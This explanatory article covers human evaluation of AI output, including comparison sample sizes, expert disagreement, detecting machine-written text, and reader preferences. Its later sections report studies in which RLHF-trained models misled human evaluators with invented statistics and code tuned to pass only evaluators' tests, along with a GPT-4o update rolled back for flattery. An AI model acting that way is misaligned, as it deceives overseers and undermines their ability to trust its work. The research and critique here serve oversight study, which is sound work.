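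Even researchers who build automatic judges leave some questions to human evaluators. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3 and post-edited ones, which people make by correcting a machine draft, 1.3. The post-edited translations may be better, or the judge may be biased towards machine wording. The paper leaves the interpretation to WMT's human evaluation.

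### Why close contests need more judgements

Even perfectly careful experts need many more comparisons when two systems are nearly equal. If one system wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For this interval to exclude a tie, n has to be at least

1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A 60% win rate requires about 92 comparisons (3.84 × 0.24/0.01), and a 52% win rate requires about 2,400 (3.84 × 0.2496/0.0004).

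| Win rate | Comparisons for the interval to exclude a tie | Comparisons for an 80% chance of showing the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 47 |
| 60% | 92 | 194 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 |

The last column is the better guide for planning. About half the time, a system with a true win rate of 60% will win less than 60% of 92 comparisons, and the interval will then include a tie.

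If each comparison takes an expert an hour, 92 comparisons take a little over two working weeks and 2,400 take 60 working weeks. For error marking, Freitag and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 951 rated segments per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to come close to the ranking from their full data. They also found that, for the same number of ratings, taking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave a more accurate ranking than taking longer stretches from a few.

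An evaluator can reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing texts on which the systems differ. If 80 of 100 pairs of translations are equally good and raters have to choose a winner, they split those 80 evenly. If system A wins 60% of the other 20, it wins 40 + 12 = 52 in total. Showing that A is better would take about 2,400 comparisons of the full mixture, but only 92 of pairs that differ. WMT did this in 2025, using a program to keep the half of the source texts whose translations varied most. The win rate on such a selection exaggerates how often an ordinary reader would notice a difference.

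For its 2026 evaluation, WMT planned to have people judge all submitted systems except obviously bad outliers, with translations shown side by side (WMT, 2026). To make this affordable, it planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on, leaving more judgements for comparisons between closely matched systems.

A difference that takes 2,400 comparisons to detect is often too small to matter. But a win rate doesn't show how serious the losing text's errors were, so a hospital also needs to count serious errors separately, even when two systems nearly tie overall.

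### GDPval and the judgement of professionals

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses expert comparison for much longer tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts with an average of 14 years in their occupation to write the tasks and had experts from the same occupation rank the results.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave the graders unlabelled work and removed model names from the files, but the blinding was incomplete because they left the content and style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who had used these systems could sometimes guess which one had written the work.

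Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. These are not all independent, because a task that is hard for one attempt is probably hard for the others. The margin of error around a 50% win rate would be 2.2 percentage points if they were independent, and 6.6 if all nine verdicts on a task were always the same. Adding graders per task has limited benefit, so a test that has to distinguish closely matched models also needs more tasks.

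In the results published in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models, with work that won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with a professional's. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this figure is mainly useful as a baseline.

The experts' verdicts combined quality with correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that mostly told it to check layout and formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. An overall preference can't show whether such a gain comes from better-looking work or fewer mistakes, but asking the experts about appearance and accuracy separately would.

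Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Tossing a coin would score 50%, so the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' margin over chance. Both agreement rates were lower for stronger models, whose work was harder to tell from a professional's. The automated grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers, and they still recommend human experts.

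Because experts are expensive, later users of the tasks may replace them with AI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses a Gemini model as the judge. In a consistency check, that model and two others agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of cases. This is higher than the experts' 71%, but the studies measured agreement differently, and models can agree because they share a bias.

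### When experts disagree

It may seem odd to call expert judgement a standard if two experienced professionals disagree so often. When other experts in GDPval reviewed cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings.

Translators who mark errors also disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement scores of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which were still higher than those for rating scales. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human annotator found only 47% of the errors in the reference annotation, and only 44% of the annotator's marks matched it.

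How much this matters depends on why experts disagree. Some disagreement is noise, as when a tired reader skips a line, and averaging more ratings reduces it. An evaluator can estimate the noise by having the same person judge the same text twice. When Zouhar and colleagues did this with the standard procedure, a person's two scores differed by an average of 5.9 points out of 100, while two people's scores differed by 15.9. Most of the disagreement between people was therefore probably not noise, although some annotators may have remembered their first score.

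Raters can also differ in strictness. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the six translators who marked Chinese to English averaged between 3.50 and 6.27 error points per segment. This had little effect on the comparison between systems, because each translator judged the same number of segments from every system. If the strictest translator had judged all of one system's output and the most lenient had judged all of an equally good system's, the first system would have received nearly twice as many error points.

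Sometimes one expert is wrong and a dictionary can confirm it, as when a translator accepts a word that doesn't exist in Serbian.

The remaining disagreements may be real differences in taste, training or priorities. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language technology research and the IT industry who had scored machine-written business proposals. The researchers had a language model predict each expert's exact scores. Without any information about the expert, the model was right 34% of the time for the most predictable expert and 2% for the least. It was much better at predicting scores for technical validity than for innovativeness, which depends more on outside knowledge and values.

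Adding the experts' own written criteria to the background information didn't help much. With one method, it made the predictions worse for seven of the nine and better for one. Lin and colleagues think experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. If so, even a rubric written by an expert may not reproduce that expert's judgement. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, and the model was a small one from 2024 that may have used the criteria badly.

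Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight.

They conclude that disagreement among experts often reflects legitimate diversity. This is plausible for judgements such as whether a product will find a market, but the study doesn't establish how much of the disagreement is legitimate. A model can fail to predict an expert's scores because the expert has unusual priorities, the scores are inconsistent, or the model is weak. A stronger test would have many experts score the same proposals twice. If scores differed clearly more between experts than between each expert's two rounds, even after adjusting for how strict each expert is, that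 would suggest the experts have different priorities.

When evaluators' tastes really differ, their average preference may not match that of any individual. Suppose ten translators compare systems A and B, and A wins 55% of the time. Five of them might favour close translation and choose A in 90% of cases, while the other five favour free translation and choose it in 20%. More comparisons would narrow the margin of error around 55%, but they wouldn't help a publisher choose, because a publisher of contracts would probably want A and a publisher of novels would probably want B. A report of this evaluation should give the percentage of cases in which each translator chose A, describe the two groups, and state how often translators gave the same verdict when they judged the same pair again.

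## What readers can tell about the text, and what they prefer

An editor can show readers two versions of a story, one by a person and one by a model, and ask which the model wrote, which they prefer and which is better written. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. A reader may recognise the model's version and still prefer it, or prefer the weaker version because it is easier to read.

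### Telling who wrote it

In 2021 Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by a language model (GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3). The workers were right between 50% and 58% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%, according to a table of earlier studies in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Results like this suggested that people could no longer recognise machine text.

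Some people can tell whether a human or a machine wrote an article. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 150 articles from eight American publications, including National Geographic and the Wall Street Journal, and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. They paid freelancers to read the articles one at a time, label each as human-written or machine-written, and explain the decision in a paragraph.

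Four of the freelancers never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. On a first batch of 60 articles, they recognised 57% of the machine articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for machine-written, so they were hardly better than the crowd workers of 2021. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Five others, who often used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting, read the same batch without any training or feedback. They recognised 93% of the machine articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones. These five later read all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

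Much of that accuracy comes from taking a majority vote. Over all 300 articles, the average expert recognised about 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones, and so was right about 91% of the time. If five readers are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be wrong on about two articles in 300. One of the five experts took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and so recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a new OpenAI model at the time, but the other four outvoted this reader.

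The experts' explanations most often mentioned these cues:

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Almost no mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
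| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound alike, and as formal as the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation |

The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but models write more grammatically than people.

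Paraphrasing the machine articles had no real effect, and the majority vote of the experts was right on all 60 articles in that batch. Russell and colleagues then compiled the experts' cues into a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who used it. The majority vote was again right every time, but the average accuracy of individual experts was about 83%, compared with about 95% on the first batch.

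These results are consistent with the 2021 result, because both studies found that people without experience of machine writing do little better than chance. The ability to recognise machine writing seems to come from reading a lot of it. However, a sample of five people is too small to show how common this ability is, and all the articles came from 2024 models. Experts who rely on the words a model uses often will have to learn new ones when the model changes.

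In a study that appeared at the ACL language technology conference in July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether experienced readers can tell AI-generated text from human text in nine languages. Nineteen language technology researchers and practitioners judged about 8,800 examples in their native languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Kazakh, Russian and Vietnamese), with an average accuracy of 87.6%. They were always right on Russian news but did no better than chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. The human texts tended to contain more names, numbers and cultural detail, and varied more in length and structure.

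The 87.6% figure overstates how well readers can identify machine text. In most of the tests, readers saw a human text beside a machine one and only had to say which was which. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone who gets 88% of such pairs right would correctly label only about 79% of single texts. Readers could also recognize some machine texts by their bullet points, since the human texts were often plain blocks, perhaps because of how the researchers had collected them.

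Wang and colleagues then had the annotators write new prompts in which they told the models how their texts differed from human ones and asked for changes such as specific details and less formulaic structure. The readers' average accuracy on the new texts fell to 72.5%. A writer who knows how machine text differs from human text can therefore hide some of the differences with a better prompt, though the models still had trouble with cultural detail and variety.

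Most readers don't have this kind of experience. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 905 adults two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. About 40% answered correctly in one experiment and 52% in another, according to a Greek report on the 2026 study, LiFO's *Έρευνα*. Knowing literature hardly helped, while experience with AI systems helped a little. If each experiment had roughly 450 participants, 40% is too far below 50% to be explained by guessing. Those readers may have noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps by assuming that the smoother story had a human author. Accuracy was somewhat higher, above chance but below 75%, in *A moral Turing test* (2026), a set of experiments on short justifications for moral and other choices.

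Detection software is more consistent than most readers. In a University of Chicago study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and 1,992 from each of four models. The best detector, Pangram, flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the machine ones. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%, while an older, free detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off on the same passages they tested it on, which favours the detectors, and they expect the results to change as models and detectors develop. Even small error rates matter when few texts come from machines. If 50 of 5,000 student essays are machine-written, a detector that flags 1% of human work and catches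 every machine essay will flag about 100 essays, half of them wrongly. Identifying who or what wrote a text also doesn't show whether it is accurate, since the paragraph about Fleming and penicillin contains the same false sentence whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Which text they prefer when nobody tells them

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how expert and general readers judge literary prose. Language models and 28 experts from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The same experts, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then saw pairs of passages without knowing who wrote them. They chose which passage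 was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

Some machine passages came from models given only instructions and a few examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on one author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage.

| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, model with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
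| Better written, model trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, model with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, model trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results mainly as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. If readers choose the machine's passage in a share p of pairs, the odds ratio in this study is

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

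For writing quality, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13 when the model had only instructions. This corresponds to p = 27%, a preference for the human passages of less than three to one, although the odds ratio looks like eight to one. The table's figures for models with only instructions come from this formula, which also reproduces Chakrabarty and colleagues' percentages for the trained models.

The extra training removed much of what marked the passages as machine-written. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions as machine-written, but only 3% of those from the trained models. Before the models were trained, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more machine-like, whereas general readers didn't mind them. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike.

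The experts chose the machine's passage more often than not once its style improved, so they weren't simply loyal to human writers. But 450 words is too short to judge a plot, and the models were from 2024. A newer model might need no extra training for the experts to prefer its writing, or it might have different clichés.

General readers in the Villanova study also gave ChatGPT's short stories higher average ratings than human-written ones for quality and engagement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Each of the 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. With only three stories on each side, one weak human story could account for much of the difference, however many readers took part. Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that non-expert readers rated poems by an older version of ChatGPT above poems by famous poets.

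The New York Times ran a far larger test in March 2026, a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: AI or Humans?" that showed readers five pairs of short passages. The newspaper said it had asked an AI to choose a piece of strong existing writing and then write its own version (quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?*, 2026). Another blog post, *Problems with AI prose*, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and reports that readers split evenly on a passage from the novel *Blood Meridian*. Kevin Roose, one of the quiz's two makers, gave preliminary results for more than 86,000 people. Braginski's *¿Son más creativas las máquinas?* reports that 54% preferred the AI's texts overall, and 67% did in one genre.

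The quiz is weak evidence despite its size. Its 86,000 participants chose to take part, and they may differ from other readers in how they feel about AI or how much they read. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about a third of a percentage point, therefore doesn't apply. The model also picked the human passages, and many readers of poetry would recognise at least one of them. FlowingData (2026) points out that passages this short don't require sustained coherence. Another critic, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment" but thinks most people probably would prefer well-prompted AI writing.

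Blind tests of non-fiction have been closer. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers compared human and machine versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs, and chose the machine version between 51% and 55% of the time. In the multilingual study, ten of the annotators also said which texts they preferred, and they picked human ones about half the time. For Chinese essays, they mostly preferred the human versions, which they found more coherent and sincere, but they chose machine text at least two thirds of the time for Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets.

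### What a label does to the same text

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, other workers saw the same pairs with one text labelled "Human Generated" and the other "AI Generated". Some workers saw the correct labels, while for others the researchers had secretly swapped them. The table shows how often people preferred the text a person had actually written.

| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
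|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Averaging the two labelled results cancels the effect of the labels. The averages for the human texts are 48%, 42% and 48%, close to the blind results. The labels moved the results 16 to 19 points either way from these averages, so they mattered more than any difference between the texts, which were hard to tell apart.

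The effect is smaller when people rate one text at a time. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, gives the average drop as 6.2%, which would take a story from 70 out of 100 to about 66. PsyPost reports that ratings fell for poems and prose, for different emotional tones, and for stories about humans, animals or robots. The same researchers had found no meaningful effect on short stories in an earlier working paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023). Attitudes may have hardened since then, or the effect may be too small to show up in some experiments.

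Readers don't necessarily act on their lower ratings. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story labelled as human or AI-written. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. People may use ratings partly to express a view about AI, which is easier than giving up a story they want to finish.

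Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also offset the effect of the text itself. In the Villanova study, the ChatGPT stories got higher ratings than the human ones, but any story got higher ratings when readers believed a person had written it. If a magazine labels its AI stories, readers might therefore rate them no higher than its human ones, even if the same readers would prefer the AI stories without labels. Labels affect model judges too, so using them doesn't avoid the problem. Princeton CDH (2025), the university's centre for digital humanities, describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of language models both judged the same text differently depending on its label.

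### Whether the preferred text is the better one

Blind comparison removes the influence of labels, but it doesn't show that the winner is the better text, because there is no independent standard of literary merit to check it against. Agreement among readers is an indirect test. If a passage's strengths are clear to anyone who reads well, good readers should tend to choose it. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which passage was better written, expert readers' agreement (kappa) was 0.41 for models given only instructions and 0.67 for trained ones. For general readers it was 0.08 and 0.12, barely above chance.

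The general readers' average preference of 57% for machine text is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them will choose. The experts' choices provide more information about the passages, although people who attended similar writing programmes may agree because they learned the same taste.

Ease of reading may explain much of lay readers' preference for AI stories. LiFO suggests that these stories are often clearer and smoother, which makes them easier to read but not deeper. Whether ease of reading is a merit depends on the text's purpose. A leaflet about a bus timetable should be easy to read, but a novelist may want the reader to slow down.

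In the multilingual study, readers who could recognise the human text usually preferred it. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards human authors, but the features that helped readers identify the machine texts, such as vague statements and abrupt transitions, may also have made those texts worse. Readers sometimes had good reason to prefer the machine text. On emotional questions from a Chinese website, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the people replying there were mean-spirited.

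In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, the journalist Sarfraz Manzoor describes giving his writing class at University College London one of his columns and a ChatGPT version of the same argument in his style, without saying which was which. Most of the class preferred ChatGPT's version, which they found better argued and more clearly structured. Many were international students who didn't know the British songs and politicians he had mentioned, and they had learned to value writing that leads the reader from one point to the next. The students who subscribed to newspapers were the least persuaded by the AI version. The vote alone would have suggested that Manzoor's column was worse, but part of the problem was that he had written it for other readers. One class and one pair of texts can't show how common this is.

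## Whether mistakes become harder to find, and whether AI help makes up for it

Nobody asked the students who preferred ChatGPT's version of Manzoor's column to look for mistakes in it. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for people who check the text to notice. Either claim can be true without the other, though writers often treat them as one. The two changes have opposite effects on how reliable the text is after checking.

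Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 reports from an old model and 1,000 from its replacement, and approves every sound one. The table shows two ways the replacement might turn out.

| | Faulty reports | Caught | Approved by mistake | Share of faulty reports approved | Share of approved reports that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 4.8% |
| New model, a quarter of the faults | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% | 3.1% |
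| New model, half the faults | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% | 6.3% |

The false acceptance rate triples in both cases. In the first, fewer faulty reports are accepted than before, because the number of faults fell by a larger factor than the false acceptance rate rose. In the second, more are accepted, even though the new model makes half as many mistakes.

### How training can reward looking right

Developers and users probably notice obvious faults first, so those are the most likely to disappear. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study in which language models checked other models' answers, fits this explanation. When a stronger model had written the answers, the checkers accepted nearly all the right ones but caught a much smaller share of the wrong ones. The stronger models also made fewer surface errors. But people may notice different errors than models do.

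Training on human feedback could also make mistakes harder to find. Raters judge a sample of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model until its outputs get high predicted scores. The scores reflect what raters approve of, which isn't always correct. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

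Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If training raises its accuracy to 55%, approval rises by 3 points. If training instead makes its wrong answers so convincing that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises by 15 points while accuracy stays the same. Training for approval therefore favours persuasion over accuracy whenever persuasion is easier to learn.

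Flattery can work the same way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### False acceptance after training on human feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on this effect. People judged a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without being told which were which.

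In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the program. Each task used 250 questions.

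Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, one using a model of evaluators' judgements on this kind of question and the other using a model of Chatbot Arena votes. They trained the programming model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, because their evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
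|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so evaluators did worse than chance with one of the trained reading models.

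Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, the trained model might have looked more misleading just because it made its mistakes on harder questions. Since the questions were the same for both versions, the difference in false acceptance has to come from what the model wrote.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradictory. One started out supporting answer A and ended up supporting B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied on their tests instead of reading it. One of its faulty programs passed every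 test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540), and the readers used their full three minutes for both versions. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

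### A flaw in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found that, in the reading task, the training program had cut off each story after a few hundred tokens. They estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The model that scored the answers wasn't given any of the story, so it couldn't reward answers for being correct, though it could still reward arguments that sounded right.

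They repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with Arena votes, in part by replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in a whole story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the training score rose.

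The programming task had a milder version of this flaw. The program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because a hurried human rater can't check a long source either. The team's paper doesn't mention this. The reply is partly convincing, since a company whose raters score answers about contracts they haven't read would create much the same conditions. But a developer who wants accurate answers would normally give the model the text the questions are about.

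Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings, so the 24-point rise in false acceptance is still a valid measurement for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But it isn't good evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. No known study has repeated the experiment with human evaluators and a newer model. Applying the result to current models means extrapolating from small models that are now several generations old.

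### Agreement on weak and strong models

If better models make subtler mistakes, raters should agree less about their output. In GDPval, experts agreed less about the work of stronger models. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, make the same claim about Persian idioms and proverbs. Two native speakers labelled six models' outputs as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as an idiom that doesn't exist. When the models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning, the raters agreed on 94.0% of outputs from Qwen3, the weakest model, and 91.5% from GPT-4.1, the strongest. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to better models producing more borderline cases, which are harder to label than obvious inventions.

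The order is reversed for kappa, which is 0.58 for Qwen3 and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. The second task, in which the models had to find Persian equivalents for English idioms, shows why.

| Model | Correct | Idiom doesn't exist | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 31% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 62% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
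| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 76% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

If two raters each say that 94% of Qwen3's idioms don't exist, they will agree about 89% of the time by chance. For GPT-4.1, whose labels are more varied, chance agreement is only about 50%. Applied to the observed agreement, these figures give kappas of about 0.64 and 0.81, close to the published ones. (In the first task, Qwen3's kappa of 0.58 doesn't fit its published labels, which imply about 0.87, so the second task is the safer one to interpret.)

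Raw agreement is highest for the weakest model, but it shows no trend among the other five. In this study, the claim that raters agree less about stronger models therefore depends on one model that almost never produced a real idiom.

GDPval provides better evidence because its experts compared whole pieces of work by capable models. But experts may also disagree about which piece is better because the two are about equally good.

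### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Using an AI system to help people find mistakes is worthwhile only if the results are better than people get alone and better than accepting what the AI system says. Often they are no better than accepting what the AI system says. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both only where people alone were better than the AI system.

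Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used this pattern to decide which cases people should see. Their Google DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models, with verdicts from high-quality human raters as the standard. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. The researchers sent sentences with confidence of 62% or less to people hired online, whom they had not selected for skill at fact-checking.

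| Who gave the verdict | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI fact-checker when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% |
| AI fact-checker when confident, otherwise people with search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Only 280 of the 1,918 sentences went to people. On these, the AI fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The last row of the table implies that people who were shown evidence were right about 85% of the time. The division also saves time. At about 25 ratings an hour and 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating all 1,918 sentences would take people about 420 hours, while rating 280 takes about 61.

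Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because they still had to decide whether a quotation supported the sentence, a step they could skip when given a verdict.

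As people gained practice, the evidence stopped making them more accurate, and the displays that pointed towards a verdict made them less accurate. A trial with newcomers may therefore overstate how much the same display would help staff who check facts every day. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

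### Talking to the model under review

Letting people ask a chatbot to defend its own answer is a kind of help that is easier to provide. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them questions that were difficult without special knowledge. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly, so someone who always accepted its answer would also score 75%. Half the participants could question the model freely, while the other half first read arguments it had written for both possible answers.

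Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage. It made people more accurate when the model was wrong but probably somewhat less accurate when it was right, as one would expect if the arguments made them more sceptical. The method might still be useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

In a second study, two groups read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also got step-by-step research guidance from GPT-4, but this gave it no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. An hour of reading may therefore persuade a reviewer that a text is sound without making the reviewer's verdict more reliable.

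Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. They suggest that much of the gain came from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not that person knows the answer. The person would then score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, five points better than the model, without finding a flaw in any of its arguments. If the model already gets right everything the person knows, the person would score only 75%, the same as by accepting every answer. The gain therefore shrinks as models learn more of what their reviewers know.

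### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. The hope is that an opponent will point out a false argument that the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their five experiments recruited 507 people online and covered little-known subjects such as mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, then chose again after reading a debate with three short turns per side. For comparison, others questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. *AI Debate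 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier tested debate on judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues also ensured that about half their judges started with a false belief.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
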